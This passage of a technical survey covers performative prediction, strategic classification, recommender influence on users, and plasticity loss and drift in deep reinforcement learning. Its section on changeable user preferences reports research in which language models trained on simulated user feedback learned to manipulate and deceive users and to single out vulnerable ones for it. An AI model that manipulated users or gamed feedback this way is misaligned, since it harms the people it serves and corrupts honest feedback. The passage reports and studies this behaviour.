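| €6 | 94 | €204 |

A shop that normally charges €5 and tries €4 for a day takes in only €240, because taste has not yet risen. Short trials therefore make the worse price, €5, look better.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

εβ/γ < 1

Here ε limits how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, β limits how much a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss (not the discount factor). In the shop these are 6, 1 and 20, so εβ/γ is 0.3, and each retraining multiplies the distance from €5 by exactly that factor. If each extra euro lowered taste by 25 points instead, the factor would be 1.25. A price ten cents above the stable one would lead to a price 12.5 cents below it, then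 one about 16 cents above, and the gap would keep growing.

If the data respond abruptly to the model's predictions, there may be no stable model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if θ is above one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining on the latest data makes θ alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, describe a real jump like this. Schools in Wisconsin give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and actual graduation rates jump at that cutoff.

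Farina and Perdomo show that even then, if a learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, a random mixture of the models it has used is approximately stable, however the data respond. In the example, a learner that retrains on all past data predicts the average outcome so far. Starting from 0, it predicts 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, and settles near 1/2. Old data hurt a learner under outside drift, but here they stop the cycle. A designer who mistook the cycle for outside drift and shortened the learner's memory would make the cycle worse.

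The mixture result also covers data that depend on every model deployed so far. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reports that a stable mixture can be turned into a single stable model under the older, stricter conditions. But stability remains a weak goal, because neither result guarantees that the stable solution is optimal.

### Policies that change their own MDP

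In reinforcement learning, the policy can change transitions as well as rewards. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) uses P_π and r_π for the transitions and rewards that result from following policy π. Its simplest example has one state, where the agent takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. The rewards are 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b.

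Whenever θ is above zero, action b is better, so the only stable policy is to always take b, which earns 1/2 per step. But occasionally taking action a raises the reward for b. The best policy takes action a 25% of the time and earns 1/2 + ε/8 per step, or 0.525 at ε = 0.2. A learner that tracks the better action misses this gain because, each time it takes action a, it sees that b would have earned more.

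Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if rewards and transitions respond smoothly and the objective includes a large enough penalty λ on uneven use of states and actions. The condition is

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, γ is again the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly rewards and transitions respond. For two states, γ = 0.9 and responses of only 0.01, λ must exceed about 40,000. With three actions, the penalty is then at least 300,000, while the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10 if single rewards are at most 1. The theorem then guarantees convergence to a policy that hardly depends on reward. Mandal and colleagues' grid-world experiments do show that regularisation affects whether retraining converges, but the theorem gives little guidance on how much a real problem needs.

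The environment may also take time to respond to a new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) models an environment that depends on both its previous condition and the current policy, and studies methods that keep a policy in place for several rounds before retraining.

Mixtures help less here than in prediction. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would earn more, on average, in the environments that the mixture creates. Local stability considers improvements only in states the current policies visit, and judges each action by assuming the agent follows those policies afterward. Suppose an agent always turns left and earns nothing. If it turned right, it would reach a room with a button that gives a reward, but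 under its current policy it would not press the button. Changing either action alone earns nothing, so the policy is locally stable, even though turning right and pressing the button would earn the reward.

Mandal proves that a learner can always reach local stability, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T, even if the environment responds abruptly. He also constructs an environment in which no mixture is close to globally stable. If the transitions under different policies differ by at most a small amount ε_P, a learner can get within about γε_P/(1 − γ)³ of global stability, and no algorithm that learns from its own trajectories can guarantee an error below about γε_P/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, these bounds are 9 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 10, ignoring constants, so the unavoidable error could be anywhere from negligible to nearly the full scale.

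Some work aims directly for the optimal policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for finding stable but suboptimal policies. Mandal notes that guarantees for optimal policies need further regularity conditions, because optimality is a stronger goal.

### The slower side leads

How fast an agent updates can affect whether it ends up at a stable policy or an optimal one. If the shop changes its price much faster than taste responds, it treats taste as given and settles at €5. If it keeps each price until taste has settled, and compares the takings at the end of each period, it finds that €4 earns more. The slow shop must compare results that include the response of taste, because if it waited and then chose the best price for the current taste, it would still end up at €5.

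*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for a decision-maker and people who adapt to its rules. In game theory, a leader moves first and takes the follower's response into account. Most earlier work treated the decision-maker as the leader, but Zrnic and colleagues argue that the side that adapts more slowly leads. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers adapt to it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, a sensible spammer chooses emails with the retrained filter in mind. Ride-sharing drivers have done something similar by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and logging back on.

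If the two sides update at sufficiently different speeds and both learn suitably, play provably approaches the best outcome for the slower side, given how the faster side responds. A company with plenty of data and computing power can therefore choose to be the slower or faster side by changing how often it updates.

Leading isn't always an advantage. In Zrnic and colleagues' linear regression example, people can raise a feature by up to B to get a higher prediction. With B = 2 and a true coefficient of 1, the results are:

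| Who leads | Shift people choose | Coefficient the model uses | People's gain | Model's avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| People | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

People shift the feature as far as they can when the model stays fixed, so the decision-maker gives it little weight. If the model reacts quickly, people who learn from the results shift the feature less, because a larger shift would make the model discount it, and both sides do better. The example relies on a model without an intercept. Everyone shifts by the same amount, so a model with an intercept could subtract the shift. Zrnic and colleagues found the same preference for letting people lead in logistic regression, but who led made no difference when people could change their features only a little.

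### When the hidden factor is what users want

In the shop, higher takings are always better, however customers' taste was formed. But if an agent is supposed to serve its users and can change what they want, it is unclear which outcomes are better. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this with an MDP whose reward function depends on the user's current preferences and beliefs, both of which the agent's actions can change. Adding those preferences and beliefs to the state makes the environment stationary, but it doesn't settle which version of the user should judge the outcome.

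In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially objects, rating the first exposure −100. That exposure makes him a believer, so he rates each later one +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore influence him if it plans three or more steps ahead, but not if it plans only one.

It doesn't follow that short planning horizons are safe. Clickbait raises engagement at once and damages trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead chooses it and one that looks further ahead avoids it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users. They compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each:

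| What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's rating at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to satisfy |
| The final user's rating of everything | Ignores any earlier objections |
| The initial user's rating of everything | Can lock in early preferences |
| Ratings by the user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving preferences, and can still change them |
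| The rating at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| The immediate rating only | Allows clickbait |
| Ratings by one "correct" set of preferences | Someone has to choose the set |
| An outcome that every possible version of the user finds at least as good as inaction | May permit only inaction |

The last objective is one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals. It allows influence only if all versions of the user would accept the result, and the two versions of Bob never agree.

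Training experiments suggest that the incentive matters in practice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often real users would reward this behavior.

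### Evidence from real platforms

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a feed can change the people who use it. Its field experiment, run in 2023, randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. The study found no detectable effect on which party they supported.

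Switching the algorithmic feed off had little effect on users' views. One likely reason is that the feed had led people to follow new accounts, mainly those of conservative activists, which they kept following after the switch. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had only switched the algorithm off, so they could not detect influence that had already happened.

This asymmetry conflicts with the basic performative models, which assume that the same policy always produces the same environment. On X, two groups with the same chronological feed could differ because one had previously used the algorithmic feed. An agent that tried a new policy and then returned to the old one would not get its old environment back, so a comparison of the two policies would depend on which came first.

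The hidden factor can also be the recommender system's own model of its users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that showed some users clips of celebrities urging them to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks after the clips stopped.

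Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender. It had rarely shown these users celebrity content, so it had little data showing that they liked it. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender then showed them more. In this account, the campaign revealed existing preferences rather than creating new ones. Random assignment establishes that the campaign raised use, but the explanation relies on further evidence, such as changes in what the feed showed afterwards. A change in the users themselves could also have contributed.

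Users can also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. A recommender that learns from clicks does not observe this resistance, which is another response to its own policy.

A more direct proposal is to limit the drift a system may cause. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests capping how far a user's preferences may move, both in a single step and in total. These caps resemble the limits on change in the regret bounds, but they constrain the agent rather than the environment. They apply to the difference between the user's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy. Nobody can observe both for the same person, so a platform would have to estimate the difference, for example by keeping a randomly chosen group of users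 on the baseline.

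## How do neural-network agents fare under drift in experiments?

Most of the guarantees so far concern agents that keep a table with a separate entry for each state and action. An agent that receives camera images or a robot's joint angles can't use a table, because it almost never gets exactly the same input twice. It uses a neural network instead, which computes every estimate from the same set of adjustable numbers, called weights.

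### One update changes many estimates

Because situations share weights, learning about one changes the estimates for others. Suppose the shop predicts full-shelf takings as a + b × (price − 5) and learns the two weights a and b. While it charges €5, only a affects the prediction. If taste falls by ten points, takings at €5 fall by €50, and the shop gradually lowers a by 50. This also lowers its predictions for €4 and €6 by €50. True takings at those prices fall by €40 and €60, so the network has roughly corrected its predictions for two prices the shop didn't try, which a table would have left out of date.

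Sharing can also make correct predictions wrong. If the shop uses the same a for low-shelf mornings, its prediction for those mornings also falls by €50, even though a low shelf sells 20 items whatever the taste. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when new learning overwrites old knowledge on a large scale.

One common protection is a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the agent draws random samples to train on. Under drift, this experience becomes outdated. Once a million-step buffer is full, the average sample is half a million steps old. While the buffer is filling, the agent also samples early experiences more often than later ones. If it draws one sample per step and discards nothing, then after a million steps it has used the 1,000th experience about seven times on average, but the 500,000th only about 0.7 times. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*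 (2026) describes work by Nikishin and colleagues on this "primacy bias", in which a network overfits to its first experiences.

### Networks that stop learning

Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated it first in image recognition. Their network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to a new pair, and so on for thousands of pairs. On early pairs it classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th pair, although the pairs had not become harder, it did little better than a linear model, or worse, at every step size they tried.

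The main reinforcement-learning test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that earns reward for moving forward. Every 2 million steps, the friction between its feet and the floor jumped to a random value between 0.02 and 2. The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. Across 100 runs, PPO did well until the first change in friction and then got steadily worse.

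Part of the failure came from Adam, the standard method for turning gradients into weight changes. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. By default, the first average has a memory of about 10 steps and the second about 1,000. If gradients jump from near zero to a constant size, the first average adjusts long before the second, and updates can briefly exceed six times their normal size. Giving both averages a memory of 100 steps prevents this surge. PPO then did much better, but its performance still declined over successive changes to the environment.

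In the failing networks, weights kept growing and many units (the simple calculations that make up a network) went dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If that happens for every input, its gradient is also zero, so ordinary training can't reactivate it.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces little-used units with new ones. It scores each unit by a running average of the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights. At intervals, it gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit does not affect the network's predictions at first. In the ant experiment, it replaced at most about one unit per layer every 40 updates. Together with a small penalty on large weights, these replacements largely preserved the agent's ability to adapt.

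PPO also collapsed when friction stayed fixed. It improved for about 3 million steps before collapsing, and by 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. The methods ranked much as they had under changing friction. An agent's changing policy keeps altering its data, which may be enough to cause the problem. The ant experiment therefore shows that long training can damage a network, but it doesn't measure how much damage drift adds.

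### Does slow change do less damage?

Dohare and colleagues also varied the pace of change, though only in supervised learning, where the network learns from correct answers. In one test, a network classified handwritten digits whose pixels they repeatedly rearranged. Over the course of 48 million examples, accuracy declined across successive arrangements, whether they changed the arrangement every 10,000 examples or every million.

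Another test came closer to drift. The inputs were strings of bits, and a few of the bits changed slowly, one flip at a time, while the rule for the correct answer stayed fixed. The learner was too small to represent the whole rule, so it had to keep adjusting to the current inputs. Over 3 million examples, its error fell at first and then rose, with every step size and all six types of unit tested.

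In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a network to memorise random labels for digit images, then repeatedly changed the labels. When the labels changed all at once, accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 changes. When each change was spread over 50 small stages, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. With two stages, accuracy was in between.

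Their explanation is that training settles in a valley of the error surface. A small change moves the valley slightly, so the network can follow it to the new lowest point, while a large change can leave the network somewhere else on the surface. They prove this for smooth valleys, provided that learning converges after each small change and before the next. The result therefore applies to frozen environments, in the sense used earlier, but does not cover a learner that is always a little behind, like the one in the bit-string test.

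In the digit experiment, Liu and Mou moved gradually from one label to another by first blending the old label into equal probabilities for all ten digits, and then blending those into the new label. Halfway through, the network was learning to give the same answer to every image, which may itself have undone some harmful specialisation. In their language experiments, which had no such stage, they gradually replaced old examples with new ones, and slower replacement again preserved learning.

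Other recent work shows how much plasticity loss depends on the rest of the agent. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, report that the amount of randomness in PPO's actions significantly affects plasticity loss. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained soft actor-critic agents on three simulated control tasks with added noise. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as observations became noisier. But in the most difficult noisy settings, the main problem was unstable value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity. The study tested noise rather than drift, but it shows that poor performance late in training isn't enough to diagnose plasticity loss.

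### Keeping fast and slow copies

*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* argues that under gradual drift, agents suffer more from losing old knowledge than from being unable to learn. Its method divides a value estimate into two parts. Successor features predict how much of each feature of the environment the agent will encounter, with later encounters counting for less, and a set of reward weights states what each feature is worth. If a robot expects six metres of progress and two collisions, and these are worth 1 and −2 each, the value is 6 − 4 = 2. (In practice, the network learns its own features, which need not have such clear meanings.)

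The method then keeps a chain of copies of the successor-feature network. Only the first copy learns directly from experience. At each update, every copy moves slightly towards its neighbours:

change in copy k = (rate towards copy k − 1) × (copy k − 1 − copy k) + (rate towards copy k + 1) × (copy k + 1 − copy k)

The copies change more slowly further along the chain. With the values in the paper's mathematical analysis, each copy changes about a quarter as fast as the one before, so the ninth is about 16,000 times slower than the second. The slow copies pull the first one back towards its earlier values. This resembles using several step sizes at once, which avoids having to choose a single memory length.

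The main experiments used four simulated bodies: a half-cheetah, a walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. Every ten episodes, the body's mass changed according to a noisy sine wave. The baselines included a standard agent called TD3 and four modified versions of it. Two were meant to restore plasticity, one with continual backpropagation and the other with a partly fresh last layer. The other two were meant to protect old knowledge, one by penalising changes to important weights and the other by applying the chain of copies to ordinary action values.

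Over five runs per setting, the protective methods did better than the plasticity methods. Continual backpropagation generally did no better than plain TD3 and collapsed completely on the humanoid. Under the largest mass changes, the chain of successor features did best, even against larger versions of the competing networks.

The advantage of successor features depended on the size and pattern of the drift. When mass changes were a quarter as large, applying the chain to ordinary action values generally worked better. Successor features lost their advantage on the quadruped and humanoid when the sine wave was not periodic, and had little or none when mass followed an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk pulled back towards an average. The paper suggests that a method based on prediction gains less when the drift is less predictable.

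The experiments do not show that plasticity was unimportant, because the paper never measures it directly. The TD3 runs lasted 2 million steps, while Dohare and colleagues' PPO agent improved for about 3 million before it collapsed. The algorithms differ, but the TD3 runs may have ended before loss of plasticity became a problem.

They also contain little drift. Each episode lasted 10,000 steps and the mass changed every 100,000 steps, so an agent experienced only about 20 masses. The successor-feature agent's buffer held a million steps, so once it was full, a random batch mixed data from about ten masses. Dohare and colleagues expect loss of plasticity to matter most for agents with small buffers or none, because a large buffer dilutes new data.

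The second environment, four rooms with slippery floors, allowed much longer runs of 20 million steps. The probability that the floor replaced the agent's chosen action with another again followed a sine wave, reaching up to 45%. Protecting old knowledge helped here too. But the rewards for two coloured boxes also swapped every 5 million steps, so the test combined gradual drift with sudden reversals. The agent eventually returned to tasks it had already learned, so the test favoured remembering them.

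### More randomness when the environment changes

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, adjust how randomly the agent acts. Many deep learners maximise reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random their choices are. The weight on this bonus, λ, is usually fixed or tuned towards a fixed level of randomness. Adaptive entropy scheduling (AES) instead raises λ when the environment seems to be changing and lowers it when the environment seems stable.

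Their rule comes from a bound on dynamic regret. If the best policy moves by ξ in a round, that round contributes at most

C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The sum is smallest at λ = √(C₁ξ/C₂), so four times as much drift calls for twice the entropy weight.

However, the derivation supports taking larger steps under faster drift, as the earlier analysis of step sizes did, whereas AES changes λ and leaves the learner's step size alone. In the original bound, the step size divides ξ, and the entropy weight λ appears in that denominator only because Wang and colleagues set the step size proportional to λ. If the two could vary separately, the bound would be lowest with no entropy bonus. The learner in the theorem also sees the slope of its loss in every round, so it has nothing to gain from exploring. The theorem also requires step sizes that never decrease, which rules out lowering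 λ when drift slows.

An agent can't observe ξ, so AES uses the errors in the agent's value predictions to estimate drift. It takes the 90th percentile of the errors in a batch, smooths it over time and uses it to set λ. The errors grow when old predictions become wrong, but they can also be large because rewards are noisy or the agent is still learning.

The theoretical schedule averages this signal over the whole run, so it responds slowly to late changes. If the signal stays at 1 for 900,000 steps and then rises to 4 for 100,000, the average is 1.3. The entropy weight then rises by 14%, whereas applying the square-root rule to the current signal would double it.

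Wang and colleagues tested AES with four learning algorithms on 12 tasks, under abrupt, linear, periodic and mixed changes as well as no change. They compared each algorithm with and without AES. Linear change is closest to slow drift. For the five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, the table gives the total reward collected over training, relative to soft actor-critic (SAC) without drift:

| Algorithm | No drift, without → with AES | Linear drift, without → with AES | Share lost to drift, without → with AES |
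|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.00 → 1.24 | 0.76 → 0.94 | 24% → 24% |
| PPO | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.64 → 0.79 | 27% → 16% |
| SQL | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.79 | 34% → 2% |
| MEow | 0.92 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.88 | 23% → 10% |

AES improved SAC's learning by the same proportion with and without drift, so there is no sign that it helped SAC cope with drift in particular. It may just be a better exploration schedule for the whole run. With AES, the other three algorithms lost a smaller share to drift. So did SAC on a second group of simulated robots, where it lost 18% instead of 31%.

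After abrupt changes, SAC with AES regained its previous performance in 7.7% of the training steps on average, compared with 14% without AES. These results suggest that AES is useful, but Wang and colleagues did not compare it with windows, restarts or change detection, and the main results table has no error bars.

### Throwing away old data

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn a model of how their actions change the state and use it to improve their policy. The agents also estimate the model's uncertainty and earn a bonus for visiting situations where it is high.

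Drift makes such a model overconfident, as in the earlier example of the two rooms. The shop's plain average of a year's full-shelf takings at €5 has a standard error of only about €3, but it ended up about €95 too high. Iten and colleagues show that the bound on the model's error needs an extra term for the drift since the oldest data in use.

They limit this term either by emptying the buffer every p episodes or by keeping only the last p. Over N episodes with a variation budget V, and leaving out constants and the complexity of the dynamics, their regret bound is

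N/√p + p^(3/2) V

The two parts are equal when p = √(N/V), which gives V^(1/4) N^(3/4), the same order as Cheung and colleagues' bound for tables. So limiting old data gives a similar guarantee for robots with continuous movements, if their dynamics are smooth enough for the theorem to apply.

In the simulations, the agents used five neural networks as their model and measured its uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. The robots' motors gradually weakened. The half-cheetah's motor strength fell from 100% towards 20%, with the remaining gap halving every 99, 139 or 347 episodes. Across environments, both forgetting methods had much lower dynamic regret than the same kind of agent without forgetting. Regret was measured against agents trained separately at fixed motor strengths.

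However, Iten and colleagues tuned the reset period or window for each environment, choosing values from 20 to 1,200 episodes. An agent facing unknown drift couldn't tune these in advance. The forgetting agents also periodically moved their weights 20% of the way towards fresh random values, so the simulations don't isolate the effect of discarding data. Moving the policy's weights further hurt performance, especially just after a buffer reset, so even in this setting it helped to keep much of the old policy while discarding the old data.

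A test on a real radio-controlled car isolated the effect of resetting the agent's data buffer. The car had to turn and park at a target, which it could do by sliding sideways at full throttle. After episode 14, the maximum throttle fell to 25% of its original value over three episodes. The agent that reset its buffer learned to park normally, while the one that kept all its data failed to adapt.

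The timing of the first reset was very favourable. The buffer reset every 15 episodes, so the first reset removed almost all the outdated data just as the throttle began to fall. If the fall had begun after episode 22, about seven episodes of full-throttle data would have stayed in the buffer until episode 30. The car experiment shows that old data can prevent a real machine from adapting, but it provides little evidence of how well a fixed schedule of resets handles changes at unknown times.

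### How well do these tests represent slow hidden drift?

The successor-feature experiments support protecting old knowledge, while Iten and colleagues' experiments support discarding old data. The drift schedules probably explain much of the difference. A mass that follows a sine wave keeps returning to earlier values, so old knowledge becomes useful again. The two less regular schedules in the successor-feature paper also revisit values within a range. If a motor only gets weaker, old data never becomes accurate again. These results don't show which approach a designer should choose without knowing what kind of drift to expect.

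Scripted schedules can also make drift easier to handle than it would be in practice. A sine wave follows a regular pattern that an agent can exploit, as does the circling target in the LILAC experiments. Exponential decay is fastest at the start and then almost stops. Even at the slowest of the half-cheetah's three rates, 86% of the change is over after 1,000 episodes. The environment is then nearly stationary, so a long run increasingly measures how well the agent learns a fixed task. The environment also changes only between episodes, which avoids the problem of it changing while the agent trains.

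Hidden mass and motor strength are unusually easy to detect because they affect almost every movement, so the robots don't face the shop's problem with rarely tried prices. Good results on these robots therefore don't show that an agent would discover an improvement in an action it rarely takes.

Researchers have also done little to study the speed of drift. The successor-feature experiments vary the size of the mass changes, which changes both their range and their speed. Iten and colleagues vary the speed by a factor of about four. In the earlier example of two actions whose payoffs swap, the speed had to vary a thousandfold to take the agent from responding only to the average to following almost every change. A comparable robot test would keep the range of masses fixed, vary the speed that widely, and include drift that never returns to earlier conditions. It would also need a control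 run without drift and, at intervals, a freshly initialised network trained on the same recent data, to distinguish an agent that tracks slowly from one that has lost its ability to learn.
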